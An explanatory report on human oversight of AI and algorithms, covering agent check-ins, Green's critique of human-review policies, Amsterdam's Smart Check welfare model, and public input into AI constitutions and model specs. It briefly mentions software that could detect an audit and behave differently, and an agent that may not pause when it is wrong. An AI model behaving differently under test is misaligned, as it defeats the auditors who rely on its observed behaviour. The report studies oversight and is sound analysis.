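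Claude also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These pauses are useful if they come when the agent is likely to be wrong, but Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. An agent that confidently misunderstands its task has no reason to ask, so agents' questions can supplement outside checks but shouldn't replace them.

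From these data, Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and should ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but the low catch rates for routine approvals support its case against approving every action. Effective monitoring is harder to achieve, because someone must be paying attention and able to act before the harm is done. By January 2026 the longest turns, about one in a thousand, lasted over 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen closely for that long.

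Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise in this way, because developers can test the result before releasing it. A benefits decision is much harder to supervise, because the system produces it almost at once and checking it takes much of the knowledge needed to make it.

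## Oversight by teams, agencies and public approval

Every form of selective review is a way to choose which decisions a person should see after an organization has decided to use an AI system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) considers the earlier question of whether a public agency should use such a system at all. He argues that requiring human review often lets agencies avoid that question.

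### Green's two criticisms

Green collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion to depart from the algorithm. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

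Green's first criticism is that people can't do what these policies ask of them. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Scores can also influence people who don't follow them. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, seeing a risk score led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to other factors.

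Green's second criticism is that promising human review makes a flawed system easier to adopt and leaves the reviewer to take the blame. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts rearrest, when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. If a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the court's worries about error and bias still apply.

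In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed the investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors mainly responsible, because they chose to introduce the system.

The second criticism would apply even if reviewers were excellent. Someone who objects to the police scanning faces in public would still object if a reviewer caught every false match.

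The experiments on reviewers that Green cites all date from 2021 or earlier, but newer ones, including Anthropic's and the European Commission's, had mostly similar results. Green's conclusion is still somewhat too sweeping, given the gains that the 2024 meta-analysis found on tasks where people outperform the AI. Green himself mentions a study of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many erroneous scores. His claims about false reassurance and blame rest on court rulings and particular cases, so newer experiments on reviewers do little to confirm or refute them.

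### Justification first, then public approval

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must make its case before it adopts an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. The process has two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report that answers these questions:

1. Is this a use that should be banned outright? Green's candidates include facial recognition and predictive policing, where greater accuracy would not remove the injustice.
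2. How much discretion does the decision need, and how trustworthy is the algorithm? To count as trustworthy, it must pass rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on the task in question, and outsiders must be able to inspect its code and training data. Higher stakes call for stricter tests.
3. If people will work with the algorithm, can they oversee it, and do decisions improve? The agency should test this in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job. It also needs a plan for monitoring them afterwards.

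Green combines the two parts of the second question in a grid:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, alone or mostly | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit |
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

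In the top left cell, Green thinks too much human involvement could make decisions worse, so he isn't simply asking for more human control. He would also presume that human oversight doesn't work until the agency shows that it does. None of the policies he surveyed required an agency to test people and the algorithm together before using them.

In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body approves or rejects it. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the city council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. A department publishes a report on the technology's uses and effects, and the council discusses it at a public meeting before deciding whether to approve the technology.

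For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the American notice-and-comment procedure. The agency announces a proposed rule, takes comments from the public and explains how the final rule responds to them. Courts often check whether the agency has done this. This is a weaker form of approval than a council vote, since the agency that wants the algorithm still makes the decision.

### When the reviewer is a team

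Most of the experiments behind Green's argument gave one person one prediction, but in many public services a group of professionals makes the decision. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) examines hospital care in England and Wales using a framework by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied the written and unwritten rules that govern how groups decide. The paper draws mainly on existing literature and includes no experiment.

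Hospitals use teams because a treatment decision can depend on several kinds of expertise and on the patient's wishes. A named consultant is responsible for each admitted patient, while colleagues remain partly liable for their own contributions. Delegation also spreads the workload and trains junior doctors.

Much of the oversight in such a team is done by asking questions. A consultant might ask a junior doctor what else could explain the symptoms and how certain they are. The answers help the consultant judge whether the recommendation is sound and, if it isn't, where the reasoning went wrong. This questioning already works imperfectly, because juniors can be reluctant to volunteer facts or challenge a senior colleague.

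A team may defer to an AI recommendation before considering the alternatives. The recommendation is also harder to question than a colleague's opinion, since the team may not know what data the system learned from or why it reached its result. A junior doctor who hesitates to contradict a consultant may be even less willing to do so when the AI recommendation matches the consultant's opinion.

Senior doctors have professional reasons to train juniors, and juniors depend on their seniors' assessments to progress. Morgan and colleagues suspect that individual clinicians have less reason to put that effort into supervising an AI. If the AI also takes over the tasks juniors train on, fewer of them may learn enough to question it.

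One remedy is to bring data scientists into the team's meetings. Hospitals have had trouble keeping such specialists, partly because the health service pays them on an administrative and clerical grade. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example of another way to divide the work, for software that looks for bleeding in CT scans. A senior radiologist audits diagnoses, while clinical safety officers watch for drift, a change in the system's performance over time. They need time set aside for this and a way to reach the radiologists who use the software.

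A team may be no better a check than one reviewer, because colleagues who discuss the same AI output aren't judging it separately. It might help to have each member write down a view before seeing the output. Morgan and colleagues call for empirical research on how teams work with AI, and Green would require an agency to produce that kind of evidence.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam carried out much of Green's first stage, but not the second, when it developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the findings of a joint investigation into the project by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

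Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, after using an algorithm to create risk profiles. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. In Amsterdam, caseworkers chose which welfare applications to send to investigators, who could demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing.

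Officials began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and find a higher share of faulty applications. They predicted it would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and how many addresses they had on file, but not their gender or nationality. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further checks.

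The design included three stages of human review. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register of government algorithms, one employee checked whether a flagged application merited investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision. Staff also received training and instructions intended to prevent automation bias. The entry doesn't mention any test of whether they caught the model's mistakes.

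**The bias tests.** The city ran its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts rechecked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results by nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
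| Share flagged among those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first two measures and against Dutch applicants on the third. When the groups differ in how often their applications merit investigation, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another, so choosing a measure is a question of values. The city chose the first measure so that each group would bear an equal share of needless investigations.

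On that measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

Data scientists then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, they gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more, and did the reverse among the rest. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the model became less fair to full-time parents, who were already more likely than others to be flagged without cause.

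In late 2021, the city presented the project to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, before the first bias results, the council told the city to stop. It argued that processing everyone's personal data this way was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to the city's own account on Openresearch.amsterdam, the council also considered it discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor and objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control.

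The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved. The elected city council learned of the plan only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start.

In a pilot in spring and summer 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, this time with real consequences. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations mostly rose, while applications flagged by the model were about as likely to merit one as those flagged by caseworkers. Bias also returned, but in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others to be.

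The threshold was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but the reversed bias was harder to explain.

The city gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and calls the bias analysis inconclusive. The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile. Lighthouse Reports gives much more detail, but it relied on totals that the city calculated, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

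Both accounts could be right about bias. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. That is about 22% more women than men, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. A pilot of this size could easily raise a serious suspicion of bias without establishing whether the model is biased.

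Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, recommended ending the project in early November 2023. He had warned that balancing the results for migrants as a whole could still leave some of them, such as migrant women, worse off. The project team wanted about 12 more months. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed in April 2024.

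The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. If the model had delivered the predicted savings, they would have covered this cost in about three months, so careful testing was cheap relative to what the city hoped to save. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, pointed out that the money could also have paid for more staff to contact residents in person.

Amsterdam then went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased too. By mid-2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. A veto for the Participation Council would have spared applicants the pilot, but the city might then never have measured its caseworkers' bias.

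### Objections to approval before use

Smart Check is good evidence for the objection that approval comes too early to reveal how a system will behave. In early 2023, the city could have shown voters a model that had passed the city's chosen fairness test, and a reasonable council might have approved it. According to the Algorithm Register entry, the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. That claim was still there when the city last edited the entry in September 2025, two years after the pilot. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts says discrimination can only really be determined once it has occurred.

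Green partly anticipates this by requiring agencies to keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. An approving body could go further and authorise only a small pilot, then vote again on the results. Amsterdam's pilot worked much like this, exposing the problem before the city committed to the model. The applicants in the pilot still bore the risk. Ongoing audits are also useful only if someone has the power and a reason to act on them. Groot Wassink had both, and he told the council he would have found it very hard to defend a biased algorithm.

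Agencies can also treat consultation as a formality. Amsterdam took the Participation Council's advice on which variables to use but not on whether to proceed. The project manager doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea. The city discontinued the council in 2024, although in its own account it credits citizen participation with a crucial role. A vote like the one in Cambridge is harder to ignore, especially if it is held before an agency has spent years on a system.

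A body with a veto can also make mistakes, such as rejecting a biased model and leaving a more biased human process in place. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why AI systems should have to meet a higher standard than people do. The best response is probably to make the agency publish results from the same tests for its current staff, so that voters can compare them with the model.

Some governments still rely mainly on the human reviewer. According to a parliamentary paper published on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications site, the Dutch data protection authority believes automated risk selection needs no specific law if consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention, though it does require other safeguards. Smart Check's three employees might well have provided meaningful intervention, but the number of investigations still rose.

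Even a sound, publicly approved system will make mistakes in individual cases, so applicants need a way to appeal to someone who can change the decision. Green warns against relying on appeals, because many people lack the knowledge or means to make one and a remedy can arrive after the harm is done. In Amsterdam, part of the harm was the investigation and the delay in payment, which a later apology would not undo. An agency could reduce the burden by telling people that a model selected them for investigation and paying them provisionally in the meantime.

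Appeals and complaints are also a poor way to detect discrimination, because each person sees only their own case. An audit can compare groups without relying on anyone to complain. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, an unfinished letter to the city council from 2024, counts 301 complaints about how people were treated between 2021 and 2023. Only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their subject description.

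## Letting the public write an AI system's rules

A vote like the one in Cambridge lets a council accept or reject a system that others have designed. By then the designers have made choices that no reviewer of single cases could make, such as Amsterdam's choice of a fairness measure. Some researchers and AI companies have therefore tried to involve the public earlier, when the rules for a system's behavior are written.

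### Society-in-the-loop

Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist then at MIT, called this putting society in the loop. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) sums up the idea as human-in-the-loop plus a social contract. In political philosophy, a social contract is the agreement by which people accept a government's power in return for the order and rights it secures.

A single supervisor is enough when everyone wants the same thing. A pilot watching an autopilot wants the plane to land safely, and so do the passengers. But with self-driving cars, a software change that protects passengers may put pedestrians at more risk. A safety driver can stop the car, but has no authority to decide how much risk pedestrians should bear to protect passengers. Rahwan argues that society has to agree on how to trade off conflicting values, such as privacy and security, and on which groups gain and which lose. He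 expects this to work more like public feedback on legislation than like approving frequent small decisions.

He thinks the tools for reaching and enforcing such an agreement are missing. Ethicists and lawyers can often recognise a wrong without being able to state what they expect in a form engineers can build. People also can't negotiate over harm to third parties until someone has measured it, which is hard when the software keeps learning and its trade-offs shift. Engineers can't always describe a system's behaviour in terms that let outsiders check it against the agreement.

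Rahwan lists some partial remedies. Auditors can feed invented job applications or traffic scenarios to a system and look for discrimination, although software might detect the test and behave differently, as some cars did in emissions tests. Voting theory offers ways to combine people's preferences. Surveys can collect people's moral views, but someone still has to work out how to turn the answers into a rule. By 2017, a website that Rahwan and his co-authors built had gathered over 30 million decisions about dilemmas for driverless cars.

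### A thousand Americans write a constitution

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried to train a language model on principles collected from the public. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the result as, to their knowledge, the first model of its kind.

They adapted Constitutional AI, a training method guided by a written list of principles (the "constitution"). The model first learns from answers that an AI has revised to fit the principles. It then produces pairs of answers, an AI picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle, and training rewards the model for giving answers like the ones picked. People can read and argue about such a list much more easily than the thousands of separate human ratings that developers otherwise rely on.

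The researchers recruited 1,002 adults through a survey company to match the American population by age, gender, income and region. They didn't match by race because the company's tools didn't track it. They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. Staff wrote 21 statements to start the process, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing principles. In pilots without example statements, people were often confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise. After casting 30 votes, participants could add statements of their own. They added 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

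Moderation left 275 statements, about a quarter of the total. Staff removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, but also ideas they thought a constitution couldn't put into effect, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. They reworded other statements to keep them in.

Staff ranked the remaining statements by how well they were supported across groups of voters, then went down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number they had counted in Anthropic's own constitution. Matching the number made training more likely to work and the comparison cleaner, but it also meant that the length of a company document determined how much of the public's list was kept.

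Three people then merged similar statements and settled their disagreements by consensus. An idea that many participants had proposed independently therefore counted once, whereas Anthropic's own list uses the word "harmless" six times. Staff then rewrote each statement as an instruction for comparing two answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." All the principles had equal weight, although participants probably cared about some much more than others.

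### How Polis scores agreement

Polis groups participants using only their votes. It uses a statistical method called principal component analysis to place them on a two-dimensional map, where people who voted alike are close together. A clustering method called k-means then divides the map into groups, which The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes as sets of participants who tend to agree with each other. Anthropic's experiment produced two groups.

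The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, written by the nonprofit behind Polis, gives the scoring formula. For each group, the chance that a random member agrees with a statement is estimated as

*P* = (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2).

The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate. The statement's score is the product of these estimates over all the groups:

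score = *P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*ₖ.

Multiplying makes this a form of bridging, because a low figure in any group lowers the whole score. Suppose group A has 80 voters, group B has 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in A | Agree in B | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should refuse political questions | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 | 0.21 |
| The AI should present several political views | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75 | 0.54 |

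A simple count favours refusal by 80 votes to 75. Polis ranks the other statement well ahead, because three quarters of both groups accept it. (Community Notes, the system that adds corrections to posts on the social network X, applies a different bridging formula.)

Neither statement would have entered the public constitution, where the lowest score to get in was 0.723. With two groups, a statement reaches that score if about 85% of each group agrees with it. Even if one group was unanimous, at least 72% of the other had to agree.

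The cut-off is less exact than it looks because the 275 statements received at most about 139 votes each on average, or about 70 from each group if the groups were the same size. With so few votes, a score near the cut-off could easily be 0.1 too high or too low by chance. The median score was 0.70, so chance probably decided whether quite a few statements were included.

Scores also depend on how the software divides people into groups, as the Computational Democracy Project acknowledges. A statement with 85% support in every group scores 0.72 with two groups but 0.44 with five. If everyone in the example above counted as one group, the refusal statement would win.

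### What the public's principles changed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. By their count, the two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities, and more often encouraged good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour.

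The researchers measured bias by asking the model questions without enough information to answer them and checking whether it fell back on stereotypes. The public model was less biased on all nine dimensions: age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's interest in accessibility. Performance on other tests hardly changed.

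| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

Elo scores come from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. The 22-point gap in harmlessness only just reached statistical significance. On the usual Elo scale, it would mean raters preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time.

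The bias result is better evidence for the content of the public's principles than for having the public write them. Anthropic's staff could have added a principle about disability themselves, and the model would presumably have improved in the same way. But they hadn't, which is a practical reason to ask the public. Each constitution had only one training run, so the size of the improvement might differ in another run.

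The public model's answers to survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of the political opinions of Americans across the spectrum, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. That isn't necessarily a failure, since participants had asked for impartiality, and people can reasonably want a chatbot that doesn't share their views.

### OpenAI consults on its Model Spec

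OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them living in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their native language.

Anthropic's experiment had asked for general principles, whereas OpenAI asked about examples. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. They also scored ready-made criteria for judging the answers and wrote their own. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec.

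People agreed with this ranker about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it may seem, because the ranker had also been trained on human preference data and might have agreed with people fairly often even if given a different document.

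OpenAI tried two ways to turn the disagreements into amendments. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, proposed new wording and kept the changes that brought the ranker's judgments closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as how people wanted the AI to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the second method is hard to use with many more participants.

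OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy and product plans. LLMBase, an AI news and services site, lists the main outcomes in *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants had also supported tailoring political content to particular audiences, but the company rejected this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It postponed a change to allow erotica for consenting adults. Participants did not get to check whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

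### Who has the last word

These exercises were advisory, and no large AI laboratory appears to have held a binding one since. OpenAI had already funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test democratic methods, according to its event page *Collective Alignment*. It had also run pilot studies with about 1,000 people before an earlier revision, announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released a dataset, described in *CoVal*, that pairs disputed prompts with explicit criteria for judging the answers. Researchers can use it to see why a crowd preferred a particular answer. Anthropic's largest recent exercise, described on its *Societal Impacts* page, asked nearly 81,000 users about their hopes and fears for AI, not about rules.

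The companies still decide what their documents say. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says any employee can propose a change and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which replaced the company's much shorter list in January 2026, describes itself as the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document doesn't specify who has to approve amendments. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey, concludes that companies have explored democratic methods but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

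In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri objects that publishing a document doesn't make its authors accountable to the people it governs. He argues that Anthropic knew from its own experiment that the public would choose differently, since 50% overlap also means 50% divergence. Yet the new 79-page constitution never mentions the experiment and, in his view, incorporates none of its lessons. Readers can easily verify the omission, but it is harder to establish that the experiment had no influence, because ideas can reach a document without a citation.

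OpenAI defends its review by arguing that participants judged individual answers and didn't have to consider the wider consequences. For example, a participant might see no harm in one persuasive message to one voter, even though millions of personalised messages could distort an election. Rahwan discusses a similar argument by the journalist Walter Lippmann, who thought the public could never know enough to settle every question of policy. Rahwan accepts much of this but replies that experts can't dictate a society's values, which have to shape the standards by which people judge experts.

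The defence is reasonable for political targeting, and OpenAI explained why it refused. But it is a better argument for letting experts veto particular proposals than for letting one company choose the questions, interpret the answers and rule on the results. The outcome resembles how Amsterdam treated its Participation Council.

A government could make the public's choice binding through its purchasing. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public with at least 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to offer a model trained on one of the three.

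This would give citizens real power without forcing any company to take part. But citizens would choose between finished texts, and companies have far more resources for writing a good one. Experts from government and industry would also prepare the training materials, so the council's independence would depend partly on the people it was meant to check.

### Whose views get in

Both companies' results depended on whom they asked. About 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so a filter for familiarity with generative AI probably excluded many people. Huang and colleagues assumed this wouldn't bias the sample too much, but didn't test that assumption. People who have never used a chatbot can still be affected by one, such as when an employer uses one to read their job application. OpenAI's requirement that participants read English excluded most of the world's population.

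Huang and colleagues say organisers should state which public they are consulting and repeat the process with others. They don't claim that their own participants speak for humanity, or even for the American public. They published their data and code, so outsiders can check how a different cut-off or grouping would have changed the results. But a different sample might have proposed different statements, and outsiders could only find that out by repeating the exercise.

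Bridging protects a minority only if its members vote differently enough on many statements for the software to identify them as a group. Suppose 5% of each opinion group are blind, and all of them oppose a statement that everyone else supports. The statement's score is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, well above Anthropic's cut-off. Huang and colleagues chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, for privacy and other ethical reasons, so they couldn't check whether anything like this had happened.

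Even a group that Polis identifies can't get a statement into the constitution without the other group's support, though it can keep one out. When the groups disagree on a subject, the constitution contains nothing about it, and the model's behaviour depends on its other training, which the company controls.

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Living constitutions* that a national AI model's constitution should record disagreement, using Denmark as their example. It would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A provision would count as contested only if the disagreement over it survived informed discussion, concerned values rather than facts, and came from a recognisable part of the population. Each contested provision would have a main version and one or more minority versions of equal standing, with a record of who proposed each and why. The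 same body would draft every version, so that the minority versions are written as carefully as the main one.

A later majority could adopt a minority version, and anyone could see whether the same people lost every time. But the model still has to answer when a user raises a contested subject. Beltoft and colleagues would let it present several positions, refer the matter to a person, or use the main version by default and keep the others for settings where they fit. Using the main version by default again favours the majority. The drafting body also decides which disagreements count as contested, so a hostile majority on that body could refuse to recognise a disagreement as contested.

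An open process could also attract people who want to sabotage it. In a simulation by Beltoft and colleagues, the constitution stayed stable when half of the citizens were malicious, as long as well-intentioned people held 75% of the seats on the drafting body. Stability therefore depends mostly on how that body's members are chosen. The researchers acknowledge that whoever designs the process makes value judgments before anyone has authorised them to.

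### Whether principles can decide cases

Under the public constitution, a model should be friendly and as objective as possible. Neither principle settles how it should respond when someone proudly shares a bad poem. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve such conflicts, and they acknowledge that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it.

Scoring statements by agreement probably makes this worse, because hardly anyone votes against respect or honesty, but people may well oppose a statement precise enough to decide a hard case. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation among participants and take it as a sign of common ground, but some of that agreement may exist only because the statements were so general.

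Vague principles seem to have some effect. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's list explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers chose such prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how often the models diverged. The researchers also did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. It also cites earlier work in which a few general principles were enough to make a model relatively harmless, but specific ones gave finer control over its behaviour.

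OpenAI addresses the vagueness of general principles by adding more specific guidance. Its Model Spec lists considerations to weigh in grey areas and gives examples of good and bad answers. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification. Few readers would have predicted that from the heading "Assume best intentions". OpenAI compares this guidance to the case law that a written constitution needs. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) develops the same comparison, describing how judges make a rule's meaning more specific by applying it to varied cases.

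If examples do so much to determine what a principle means, the people who write the examples have much of the power, and at OpenAI those people are staff. A public that votes only on principles could get every principle it wants and still dislike how the model behaves. OpenAI's 2025 exercise partly avoided this problem by starting from particular answers, but someone then had to infer general rules from them, which the company concedes is "not an exact science". Huang and colleagues suggest letting participants discuss statements with each other, as Taiwan has done in an online citizens' assembly, and asking them to judge an AI's behaviour in particular cases.

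## Letting groups judge individual cases

When people judge particular cases, nobody has to work out what a principle like "be respectful" requires. But an AI system may handle thousands of cases a day, far more than an assembly could discuss. A food charity's matching algorithm and an experimental comment filter therefore predict how people would vote. Community Notes, the correction system on X, instead collects real votes from volunteers.

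### Models that vote on food deliveries

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, takes surplus food from shops and other donors. For each donation, an employee called a dispatcher chooses an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day a dispatcher handles more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives, because donors are often in wealthier ones, and the staff were unsure how to balance helping poorer areas against keeping drives short.

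Over a year, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, had the people involved build an algorithm for deciding which organisation gets a donation. It contained 23 models, each representing one participant's views: three from staff, eight from recipient organisations, six from volunteers and six from donors. To build a model, a participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation, given facts such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last delivery. Software then estimated how much weight that person gave each factor.

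Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, then chose whether those rules or the software's learned model represented them better. Ten chose the learned model. One employee had favoured poverty and income when she wrote rules, but gave more weight to travel time when she compared pairs, which reminded her of real deliveries. She kept the learned model because she thought travel time and the last donation mattered most in practice. It isn't obvious which version was closer to her considered view, and the way researchers ask the questions can affect the votes a model later casts.

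For each new donation, every model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. If there are *m* recipients, each model's first choice gets *m* − 1 points, its second gets *m* − 2, and so on down to zero for the last. All but one of the participants thought voting power should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave staff 46 votes out of 100, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11.

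Suppose a donation could go to a pantry, a shelter or a youth club, and everyone within a group agrees.

| Group | Votes | First choice (2 points) | Second choice (1 point) | Last choice (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Pantry | Shelter | Youth club |
| Recipients | 24 | Youth club | Shelter | Pantry |
| Volunteers | 19 | Shelter | Youth club | Pantry |
| Donors | 11 | Pantry | Shelter | Youth club |

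The pantry scores 2 × (46 + 11) = 114. The shelter scores 46 + 24 + 11 + (2 × 19) = 119, and the youth club gets the remaining 67. The shelter wins because nobody ranked it last, even though 57 of the 100 votes put the pantry first. The weights matter as much as the rule. Three employees share 46 votes and six donors share 11, so each employee has about as many votes as eight donors.

### What the food algorithm changed

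The researchers tested the algorithm on the charity's records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018. *WeBuildAI* compares the algorithm's choices with the dispatchers'. The Gini index in the table measures inequality, from 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations to 100 if one gets them all.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
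| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random would have spread the donations even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but would not have favoured poorer areas. The algorithm favoured them and still shortened the typical drive, so the old distribution was probably due more to habit than to a conflict between fairness and efficiency. Lee and colleagues suggest that dispatchers tended to remember organisations they had chosen recently.

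This was a simulation, so it can't show whether volunteers would have accepted the new routes. It also left out the dispatcher, who in the design chooses from the algorithm's top twelve recipients. Almost all participants liked having a person make the final choice, and one employee gave the example of knowing which organisation makes peach pies. But a dispatcher who keeps picking familiar names from the list could undo some of the improvement.

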